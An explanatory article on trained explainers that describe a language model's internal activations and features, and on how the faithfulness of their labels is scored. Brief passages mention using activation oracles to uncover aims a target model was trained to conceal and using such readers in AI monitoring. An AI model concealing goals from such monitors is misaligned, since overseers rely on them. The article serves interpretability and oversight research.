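# When a trained explainer can be trusted to describe a larger model

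## What is a trained explainer, and why use a small one on a large model?

A trained explainer is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to describe in words what some internal part of another language model represents. The model it describes is called the target model. The target's internals are lists of numbers, and the explainer turns them into a phrase such as "city names", a short paragraph, or an answer to a question. Papers also call explainers verbalizers, decoders or oracles. Researchers use them because a large model has far more internal parts than people can inspect, and because the model's own account of its reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. An explainer can quickly describe the internals directly, but its descriptions are just as fluent when they are wrong.

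### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it, so the stream after layer 10 is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of the first ten layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters that appears throughout this research, a residual stream activation is 4,096 numbers long.

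Layers also contain neurons, single units that each take one value per token. Many neurons respond to more than one thing, and researchers call these polysemantic. For example, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found "bible" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model, that were also active on text with no biblical content.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find cleaner units. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. In a lightly simplified version of the notation of He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, it computes

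f = σ(E(x − a) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the activation, E and D are learned matrices (the encoder and the decoder), a, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function. The vector f is much longer than x, and x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x from it. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of f, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The rebuilt activation is x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + c, where vᵢ is column i of D. Each vᵢ is a fixed direction in the target's activation space, which this literature calls a feature, and fᵢ measures how strongly that feature is active on the current token.

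The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found it by training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, and described it in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. According to Anthropic, the feature is active on English mentions of the bridge, on discussions of it in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of it. Anthropic also reported that when the researchers turned the feature up, Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge. However, a critical response, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The label describes the feature's strongest responses, and can be misleading about the rest even if it fits those well.

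### Four ways of getting words from internals

The oldest of the four automated approaches shows a general-purpose model the texts that activate a unit most strongly, with highlighting or activation values to mark where the unit is active, and asks for the common pattern. The model responds with a label and needs no special training. In an example from EleutherAI, an open-source research group, the highlighted phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "more than meets the eye", which a competent reader would label "idioms". *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or better. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly, that the technique worked worse on larger models and that GPT-4's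 explanations were worse than human ones.

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce turned this into a trained explainer in 2024. Their explainer still reads example texts, but it is trained on the best of many candidate descriptions. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons, and a separate scoring model picked the one that best predicted when the neuron is active. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the chosen descriptions, then used it to describe all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the best of 25 attempts for each. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on descriptions of 8,000 of those neurons, and this small explainer scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini it had learned from. The public database still uses the GPT-4o-mini descriptions because the team could generate them faster through an API than by running the small model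 on its own GPUs.

A second approach gives the explainer the feature's direction itself instead of example texts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on pairs of a direction vᵢ from an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and the feature's label on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts features and machine-written descriptions of them. The explainer learns to give the existing label high probability when it receives the vector. After training, it can label a direction it has never seen, without a search for texts that activate the feature.

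He and colleagues start the same way, then add a signal from the target model. Their explainer proposes several labels for a feature, another model writes sample texts to fit each label, and the target processes those texts. A label whose texts activate the feature strongly becomes the preferred answer, and a plausible label whose texts activate it less becomes the rejected one. The explainer then trains on these pairs. The added signal matters because a model that learns only to copy labels cannot correct a bad one.

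An activation oracle takes a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", as well as one or more activations from the target, and gives a free-form answer. It never receives the text that the activations came from. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built one by fine-tuning a copy of the target on about a million examples with known answers. Some 64,000 were questions about a system prompt (the hidden instructions that set up a chat model), where the answer follows from the prompt. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions from existing classification datasets. In the other 600,000, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the place the activation came from, so any text could supply examples without human labelling. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle mainly on finding things that a target model had learned to conceal.

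The fourth approach, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs no labels or known answers in its main training stage. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA is a pair of models. The verbalizer writes a short text describing an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both are trained together to bring the rebuilt activation close to the original. The user asks no question, so the explanation cannot pick up hints from one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) groups NLAs and activation oracles together as "readers", since a monitoring system can use the text from either in the same way. The method also runs on hardware that is modest by the standards of commercial models. *Evaluating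 and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, verbalizing the activation at a single token in layer 24.

### Putting a vector into a prompt

A language model expects tokens, so an explainer that works from vectors needs a way in. Karvonen and colleagues write a prompt containing the number of the layer the activation came from, a placeholder (an ordinary question mark) for each vector, and the question. The explainer starts processing this prompt as usual. At an early layer, layer 1 counting from 0, the placeholder's position holds some vector h. The program then adds the target's vector v to it, after scaling v to the length of h:

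h′ = h + (|h| / |v|) v

The remaining layers run on h′, and the explainer writes its answer. As a toy example, let h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 10). Their lengths are 5 and 10, so the program halves v to (0, 5) and adds it to h, which gives h′ = (3, 9).

The vectors are scaled because those from different layers, or from an SAE's dictionary, differ greatly in length, and an untrained model is sensitive to this. When Li and colleagues tested SelfIE, a method that inserts a vector into a model without fine-tuning, they tried five strengths from v to 50v and kept the best explanation for each feature. Matching the lengths removes the need for such tuning, but the explainer then receives only the direction of v. This is harmless for a feature, which is only a direction, but it discards any information in the length of a raw activation.

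Karvonen and colleagues add the vector to h because overwriting h made activations grow during training, by a factor of 20 when they injected at layer 0 and 100,000 at layer 1. But their own oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 overwrites at layer 0, and the NLA verbalizer overwrites the embedding of a special token with a rescaled activation.

The formula works only if h and v are lists of the same length. He and colleagues ensure this by building each explainer from the chat version of its target, which has the same width. When the widths differ, Li and colleagues multiply v by a learned projection matrix, which converts it from the target's length to the explainer's. They train one matrix for each layer of the target.

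A projection also has to translate between the two models' representations. Models trained separately won't necessarily store the same concept along the same direction, so the explainer may be unable to interpret a vector even if it has the right length. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B to label features of the 8B model. When the projection started from random numbers, the labels averaged 63.9 out of 100 for similarity to the reference labels. The average rose to 74.1 when they first trained the projection to map the 8B model's activations onto the 70B model's activations for the same text.

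*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a more elaborate translator, an adapter that converts one activation into several artificial tokens at the front of the explainer's prompt. The adapter first learns to help a frozen explainer recover the text that led up to the activation. Then the adapter and explainer train together on questions. Once an explainer has learned to answer questions about one target model, its developers can leave it unchanged and train only a new adapter for the next target, but each layer they want to read needs its own adapter.

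### The economic case

SAEs produce a very large number of features. The set that Li and colleagues used has about 131,000 per layer, or about 4.2 million over the 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the most extensive open collection at the time had tens of millions of features for two small Gemma 2 models from Google. It gives an expected count of hundreds of millions, perhaps billions, for models of 70 to 405 billion parameters. The human expert in Choi and colleagues' study spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron. At that pace, a single layer of 131,000 features would take about 7,900 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

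The case for a trained explainer is less clear-cut when the alternative is a general-purpose model rather than human labour. EleutherAI calculated that, at July 2024 prices, writing one explanation for each of a million features cost $160 with GPT-4o-mini and $3,400 with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, one layer of 131,000 features would cost about $21 or $450. A trained explainer would therefore save little money if a single unchecked label per feature is enough.

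Good labels cost more. Bills and colleagues score a description by having a model predict the unit's activity token by token from the description alone. EleutherAI estimated that this method, called simulation, would have added $4,700 per million features with GPT-4o-mini, about thirty times the cost of writing the explanations. Choi and colleagues paid roughly $21,000 for their neuron database, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Most of that went on generating 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activity, and the rest on scoring them. Generation used about 111,000 input tokens per neuron and only 1,300 output tokens, so nearly all the text the model processed was examples.

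Fine-tuning an explainer saves money in two ways. First, a fine-tuned explainer needs fewer attempts. Choi and colleagues estimate that an untrained GPT-4o-mini would have to write 150 descriptions to match the best of 50 from the fine-tuned version. Second, an explainer that takes vectors as input doesn't need to read examples, so nobody has to search a large body of text for them. It needs labels to learn from, but perhaps not many. Li and colleagues' Llama explainer reached between 71% and 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, with 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the training features. If the explainer generalises well to the remaining features, a laboratory could therefore pay for careful labels on a small sample and use the explainer to describe the rest.

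There is little research on how small an explainer can be. Most trained explainers are as large as their targets, because their developers start from a copy of the target or a closely related model. Activation oracles are still practical to train at that size. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. NLAs take far more compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues spent a day and a half on 16 GPUs on the joint training stage for Gemma-3-27B. The trained NLA then generates about 500 tokens to explain each activation, so running it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

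*Universal Activation Verbalizer* has the most direct evidence for a small model reading a large one. A single 4-billion-parameter explainer, with an adapter for each target, read activations from models of up to 34 billion parameters. One pass through the training data took 14.3 GPU-hours, compared with 33.6 for a 12-billion-parameter model reading itself, though the small explainer's predictions on held-out answers were slightly worse. Part of that saving came from storing the target's activations beforehand, which kept the target out of GPU memory during training. The texts were at most 64 tokens long, and a 34-billion-parameter model is much smaller than frontier models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but their explainer was as large as the target, so their results support using explainers on frontier models but don't show whether small ones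 would work.

### Two senses of "narrow"

Researchers call these explainers narrow, which can refer to two different limitations. The first is that the explainer has learned only one task. A model that has only been trained to turn feature directions into labels can't be used to find out whether a feature influences the target's answer, and it may get worse at labelling if its developers train it on something else. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, an explainer trained to classify and summarise texts was then trained on fact retrieval. Its similarity score on the original tasks fell from 0.314 to 0.195, whereas training on all the tasks at once kept it at 0.314. An explainer can also keep doing its earlier task when given a new one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some models on two or three million examples of reproducing the text before an activation, then trained them to answer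 questions. On one test, these models tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.

The other limitation is that a supervised explainer can learn only from cases where somebody already knows, or can work out, what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as the core weakness of supervised methods, because it keeps the training data narrow and leaves the explainer to generalise everywhere else. Even a slight difference between training and use can matter. Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle generalised poorly if they always took the activation from the same position in the text, such as the last token before the end marker, so they had to vary the position. Known answers are also hardest to collect for the cases that most need explaining, such as a rare feature or a concealed aim. An explainer will usually give an answer in those cases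 anyway. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and report that the oracles often guess.

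## What makes a description faithful, and how is it scored?

A description is faithful if it is true of the unit it describes, but researchers differ on which facts about the unit it has to get right. Some check only whether it fits the texts on which the unit is active. Others check whether the unit changes the model's output in the way the description suggests. Each common score tests only one part of the unit's behavior, so a description can score well and still be wrong about the rest.

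### Four things a label can mean

Suppose an explainer labels a neuron "years from 2000 to 2003". A reader could take this to mean any of the following:

- The neuron is active on texts that mention those years.
- It is active on nothing else.
- Raising its activity makes the model write about those years.
- The model relies on it for a particular task, such as completing "The year after 2001 is".

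Precision and recall measure the two statements about when the neuron is active. They treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity:

precision = active texts that fit the label / all texts that fit the label

recall = active texts that fit the label / all active texts

Precision is low when many texts that fit the label don't activate the unit, usually because the label is too broad. Recall is low when the unit is also active on texts that the label doesn't cover. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, while "animal" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

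A unit's effect on the output can be very different from the inputs that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is mainly active on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. The feature seems to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The label "business competition" would therefore accurately describe only the feature's inputs, and "war" only its effect.

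Even if amplifying a feature changes the output, that doesn't show that the feature caused a particular answer. Researchers usually hold the amplified feature at a high value on every token, which may never happen in normal use. To show that the feature caused an answer, they would have to change it in that case and check that the answer changes as expected from the label. Li and colleagues train explainers to predict the effects of changing the target's activations, which they treat as a separate skill from labelling features.

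### The simulator score

The simulation method of Bills and colleagues became the standard way to score labels. The simulator score is the correlation between the token-by-token predictions s of the model that reads the label (the simulator) and the true activations a over n tokens:

ρ = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(sᵢ − μₛ) / (σₐσₛ)

Here μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. In a toy example with five tokens, the true activations are (0, 0, 0, 0, 10) and the simulator predicts (0, 0, 0, 10, 10). The one false alarm lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.61.

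A false alarm only lowers the score if the sample contains a text that triggers it. Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten texts, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how easily this sample hides an error. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction p of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

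1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the error will show up about 0.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the label can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

The score also depends on the simulator. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, reports that the same labels scored higher on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator than with Llama 3.1 70B. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) warns that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns instead of the quality of the label.

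### The 2023 test of GPT-4's labels

Huang and colleagues checked whether labels with high simulator scores were right. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose GPT-4 labels had scored 0.8 or better. Those 1,700 are about the top 0.6% of the model's neurons.

Their observational test looked for two kinds of error. To find false alarms, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence containing each one, then checked whether the neuron was active on that word or phrase. To find activity that the label missed, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the label. A neuron labeled "days of the week" showed both kinds of error. It was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration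 of Independence. Across labels, precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons.

Within this group of 300 labels, the correlation between simulator score and F1 score was −0.1. This is only limited evidence against the simulator score, because all the labels had simulator scores between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to measure. The test was also strict. It counted any activation above zero as active, while the simulator score is computed mostly on the strongest activations. Still, these were the best labels available, and they missed half of the neurons' activity.

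The second test was causal. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". They run the model on this prompt, but replace one neuron's value with the value it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap gives the expected answer.

The experiments involved converting units, comparing numbers, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. For each concept, the researchers swapped a group of neurons picked by the score of a matching GPT-4 label, at random, or by how closely the neuron's activity tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, the neurons picked by label did about as well as random ones. Neurons picked by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than those picked by activity. The researchers found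 no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

The causal result may reflect how the model uses neurons more than how good the labels are. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the causal effect, which is still hundreds of neurons. If a model spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, no label for one of them could pass this test. The study used GPT-2 XL, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, and did not cover SAE features, so its error rates don't carry over to current explainers or frontier models. The flaw in the simulator score still applies to them because it comes from how the texts are sampled.

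### Detection, fuzzing and generated texts

Paulo and colleagues replaced the token-by-token predictions with yes-or-no questions, reasoning that an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all texts and the main thing to predict is whether it is active at all. In detection, a judge model is given a label and several short texts and identifies which texts activate the feature. To compare labelling methods, they used 100 inactive texts per feature and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range.

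Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The judge receives texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens. A label that names the right word but ignores the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, while a label that gives the right topic but the wrong word can still pass detection.

Both methods cost less than a fifth as much as simulation, which makes it practical to include weak activations. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive texts, but got worse as the activations got weaker. On 81 labels, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, the raters judged each label against one context at a time, so they had little chance to notice false alarms elsewhere. In an earlier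 trial by EleutherAI, the judge rejected almost none of the wrongly marked tokens, even though the wrong marks were random.

Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores that don't need a judge to answer questions. Surprisal scoring measures whether a label makes the active texts more predictable to a language model than the inactive ones. Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query and checks whether active texts match it better than inactive ones. The two scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.34 and 0.32, respectively, but embedding scoring costs about $50 for 100,000 features, so it is useful for a first pass.

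Generative accuracy works in the opposite direction. A model writes new texts to fit the label, and the score is the share of those texts that activate the unit in the target model. He and colleagues use the same kind of check to train their explainer. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation method with four separate scores, gives an example of a label that fails this check. The label is "belt", but the feature is active on the expression "under someone's belt". Sentences written to fit the label don't reliably activate the feature, even though the natural texts that activate it fit the label well.

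Texts generated from a label can't show what else activates a unit, so a polysemantic neuron can pass with a label for just one of its meanings. A label that is too broad can also pass, depending on what the writing model tends to write. EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" will pass if the model happens to write sentences with "don't stop".

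Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a version of this test as their input score. A model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the first group has the higher mean activation. This test is easy to pass for SAE features, which are inactive on most text. If the feature is inactive on the whole second group, the label passes even if only one sentence in the first group activates it.

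Puri and colleagues separate several of these properties. Their clarity score compares activations on generated texts with those on random natural ones. Responsiveness and purity both use natural texts that a model has rated for whether they express the concept. Purity falls when unrelated texts also activate the unit strongly. (In the terms used above this is a failure of recall, but Puri and colleagues call it low precision, because they treat the activation as a prediction of the concept instead of the other way round.)

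Puri and colleagues applied these scores to the labels that Choi and colleagues had published for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of labels with the highest simulator scores did only slightly better than the average label on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. They attribute these labels' low purity to training the explainer on descriptions chosen for their simulator scores. If that is right, training an explainer on one score can build that score's weaknesses into the labels it writes.

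### Scoring effects on the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues score a label by its feature's effect on what the target writes. They give the target three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and have it continue each one with the feature amplified at four different strengths, which produces 12 short texts. They do the same for two other features chosen at random, then show a judge the label and the three sets of texts. The label passes if the judge picks the set that came from its feature, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

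The usual labels, written from the texts that most activate a feature, did only moderately well, passing about 49% of the time on SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote labels from outputs, using two methods. One multiplies the feature's vector by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, which shows the tokens the feature promotes. The other amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more likely. These labels passed about 55% to 57% of the time but were generally worse at describing the inputs that activate a feature. Combining both kinds of evidence raised both scores.

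The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both the input and the output test. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. An explainer that learns only from input labels would therefore miss part of what many features do, even if it copied every label perfectly.

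The output score can reward a vague label, because the alternatives are random features that may be about something else entirely. For example, the label "animals" might win when the alternatives are about law and dates, even if the feature's real effect is specific to horses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the score as fairly noisy.

The intervention score of Paulo and colleagues avoids the multiple choice. A language model reads text that the target wrote with the feature changed, and text that it wrote normally. The score is how much more likely the model finds the label z after the changed text:

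S = E[log p(z | changed text)] − E[log p(z | normal text)]

E is an average over prompts. The researchers compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can force the target to repeat one word, which would be very easy to describe. They define strength as the average KL divergence, which measures how far the intervention shifts the target's next-token probabilities.

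In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One such feature makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Each feature had two labels, one written from its inputs and one from its effects, so the comparison doesn't show that the same label can pass one test and fail the other. It does suggest that a feature can get a low fuzzing score because the explainer was describing its inputs when its effects were easier to describe.

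Puri and colleagues use the word "faithfulness" only for effects on the output. They measure the share of outputs that express the concept at several strengths, R, and the share when the feature is set to zero, R₀:

faithfulness = max(max(R) − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

In the main comparison, SAE features in Gemma-2 2B averaged about 0.17 and neurons about 0.01. On average, an SAE feature at its best strength therefore achieved about a sixth of the possible increase, and a single neuron almost none, which fits the causal results for GPT-2 XL. A low score could mean either that the label is wrong or that the feature has little effect. The formula also gives no credit to features that suppress a concept.

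All three output scores measure what changing a feature can do on general prompts, but not whether the feature caused a particular behaviour. The swapping test of Huang and colleagues comes closest to measuring that, but for each concept it needs a specially built task that the target model already solves perfectly. Building such tasks for millions of features is hard.

### Agreement with a reference label

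Trained explainers are often scored without running the target model. Li and colleagues, for instance, compare the explainer's label for a feature with an existing one. According to Feldhus and Kopf, a common way to compare two labels is to convert both into vectors with an embedding model and take the cosine similarity, which is highest when the vectors point in the same direction.

Scoring a description by its similarity to a reference is quick and works well if the reference is right. If the reference is wrong, an explainer scores high for repeating the error and low for correcting it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reduces this risk by having a model check the reference labels against activating examples and discard vague or mixed ones. Similarity scores can also miss small differences in wording that matter. "Stop" and "stop after don't" are close in meaning, but "stop" may fit far more texts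 where the feature is inactive.

Explanations of a single activation need other checks, because there is no set of activating texts to compare with a label. Researchers score activation oracles on questions with known answers, and natural language autoencoders on how closely the activation rebuilt from the explanation matches the original.

### Why rare features get flattering scores

An SAE feature is typically active on less than 0.01% of texts, according to Paulo and colleagues. At that rate, a label can do very well on a standard test and still be wrong about most of the texts it fits. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 1,000,000 text snippets, and its label fits 1,000 snippets, 90 of them active:

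| | Label fits | Label doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Feature inactive | 910 | 998,990 | 999,900 |

Recall is 90/100, or 90%, and precision is 90/1,000, or 9%. Someone who used the label to predict when the feature is active would be wrong about 910 of the 1,000 snippets that fit the label.

A judge that applies the label perfectly now scores the 100 active snippets and 100 random inactive ones. It gets 90 of the active snippets right. Only 910 of the 999,900 inactive snippets (0.091%) fit the label, so a random 100 of them contain 0.09 false alarms on average, and more than nine times out of ten they contain none. On average, the judge gets about 189.9 of the 200 snippets right, or 95%.

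The general relationship is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where r is recall, π is the share of texts on which the feature is active, and f is the share of inactive texts that fit the label. The balanced test measures r and f but leaves out π. If the feature were active on 10,000 snippets instead of 100, with r and f unchanged, the test would still give 95%, but precision would be 91% instead of 9%.

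Oikarinen and colleagues found the same problem in real units from vision and language models. They took correct labels, added random inputs to double the number each label covered, and checked whether the score fell. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active and on inactive inputs, fell for only 54% of units. Correlation fell for 60% when computed on a sample of top and random inputs, as in the simulator score, and for over 99% when computed on an ordinary random sample. F1 also fell for over 99%. In simulated units that were active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall detected the change, so the other metrics failed because units were rarely active.

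*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses F1 because mean accuracy is misleading when features are inactive most of the time. But F1 can still be misleading if the sample is unrepresentative. In the example above, F1 is 0.16 over the full million snippets and 0.95 on the balanced test.

Balanced tests are still common. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores each label on four active and four inactive texts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 active texts and 50 random inactive ones. It also adds up to 50 harder texts, in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. A broad label is much more likely to fit these harder texts than random ones.

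EleutherAI had the same problem when it tried to use labels to predict which features in a layer are active. Its SAE for Gemma 2 9B had 131,000 features, of which about 50 were active on any token. Given the labels, a language model correctly rejected about 90% of inactive features, but that still left around 13,000 false alarms per token. It found only 42% of the active features, or about 21 of the 50. EleutherAI estimated that for the labels to be useful for this purpose, the model would have to reject 99.9% to 99.99% of inactive features.

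For a rare feature, the inactive texts in a test should mostly be ones that fit the label. In the worked example, a researcher would need about 1,100 random inactive snippets to expect one false alarm. If the researcher instead collected 100 snippets that fit the label and ran the target on them, about 91 would leave the feature inactive, clearly showing that the label is too broad. Measuring recall requires a separate sample of active texts, including weakly active ones.

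### One label for many features

A label may also describe a feature correctly without distinguishing it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. McCann reanalysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features.

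McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average and leave 2.85, equivalent to choosing among about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

Detection can't reveal this because it tests one feature at a time. If two features are active on the same test texts and have the same label, they get the same score. McCann suggests a discrimination score that compares each feature with its closest neighbours. For a feature f and a neighbour g, a judge sees one text that activates f but not g and one that activates g but not f, and rates how well each fits f's label. The score is the share of pairs in which f's text gets the higher rating. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. McCann estimates that using eight neighbours and four pairs for each would take roughly 32 times as much compute as a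 detection score, and has not yet tried the method on machine-written labels.

The 82% figure probably overstates the problem for a typical set of features. The labels came from a project that studied particular behaviours, and McCann notes that many of the Gemma features belong to the same conceptual area. The 101 "plural nouns" features also come from two models and 18 layers, and a model may well track plural nouns at many layers. A shared label can be adequate for someone who only wants to know what a feature responds to. It is a problem for someone who wants to find the one feature to switch off, or who reads that a model "uses the plural nouns feature" and assumes there is only one.

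Collision is also partly a precision problem. If two features in the same layer share a label but are active on different texts, the label must be wrong about some texts for at least one of them. The experts' comments on features labelled "plural nouns" include details that the labels omit, such as "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages", which would help to tell the features apart. The labels average three words, so an explainer trained to write equally short ones would have little room for such details.

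## How good are the labels that explainers learn from?

Most explainers that label features learn from labels that another model wrote, usually those on Neuronpedia. Nobody has a list of correct labels to check these against. In the largest expert check so far, three researchers each sorted all 16,384 features of one SAE with the help of a classifier. They judged about half to be well explained, and most of the others had no clear pattern to explain. An explainer that only imitates such labels seems to be about as good as they are. Training on the target's measured activations produces better labels but may favor ones that are too narrow.

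### How the labels are made and where they go wrong

A general-purpose model writes each Neuronpedia label by reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describing what they have in common. GPT-4o-mini wrote the default labels that He and colleagues used for training. The site also has labels from stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A labelling model that sees only a feature's strongest examples can miss part of what the feature responds to. Suppose a fifth of a feature's active texts involve a second meaning. Five random examples would all miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and 40 random examples almost never would. But if the feature is only weakly active on the second meaning, even the 40 strongest examples may not include it. This may be why clarity rose only from 0.56 to 0.60, and purity from 0.67 to 0.71, when Puri and colleagues gave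 the labelling model 50 strongly activating texts instead of 5.

Labels are also often too broad. One feature in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B activates on text about the programming language Dart, but its default label is "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". When He et al. had a model write a text to fit this label, it wrote about a button on a web page, and the feature's activation on that text was zero.

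Polysemantic features are also hard to label, because a short label must either leave out some of the meanings or be vague enough to include them all. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that is strongly active on the word "each" but also on many unrelated words. Any short phrase that covered all of these words would also cover a lot of other text.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, address both problems. To catch labels that are too broad, they test each label on sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do. In the Dart case, such a sentence might be about JavaScript. They report that this test reveals biases in existing labelling methods. They also replace the single phrase with a structured label made of several components, which can cover more than one meaning, and refine it repeatedly.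 Both the structure and the refinement improved the labels.

A broad label can also make a feature sound more abstract than it is. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* that features selected for being active during reasoning may instead track words that often accompany reasoning. They test this by inserting such words into other text and by having a language model look for counterexamples to the label.

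Puri and colleagues measured how much better the default labels could be. They took 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B and wrote new labels, also from the strongest examples, but with different prompts and text processing:

| Labels | Features in SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
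| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

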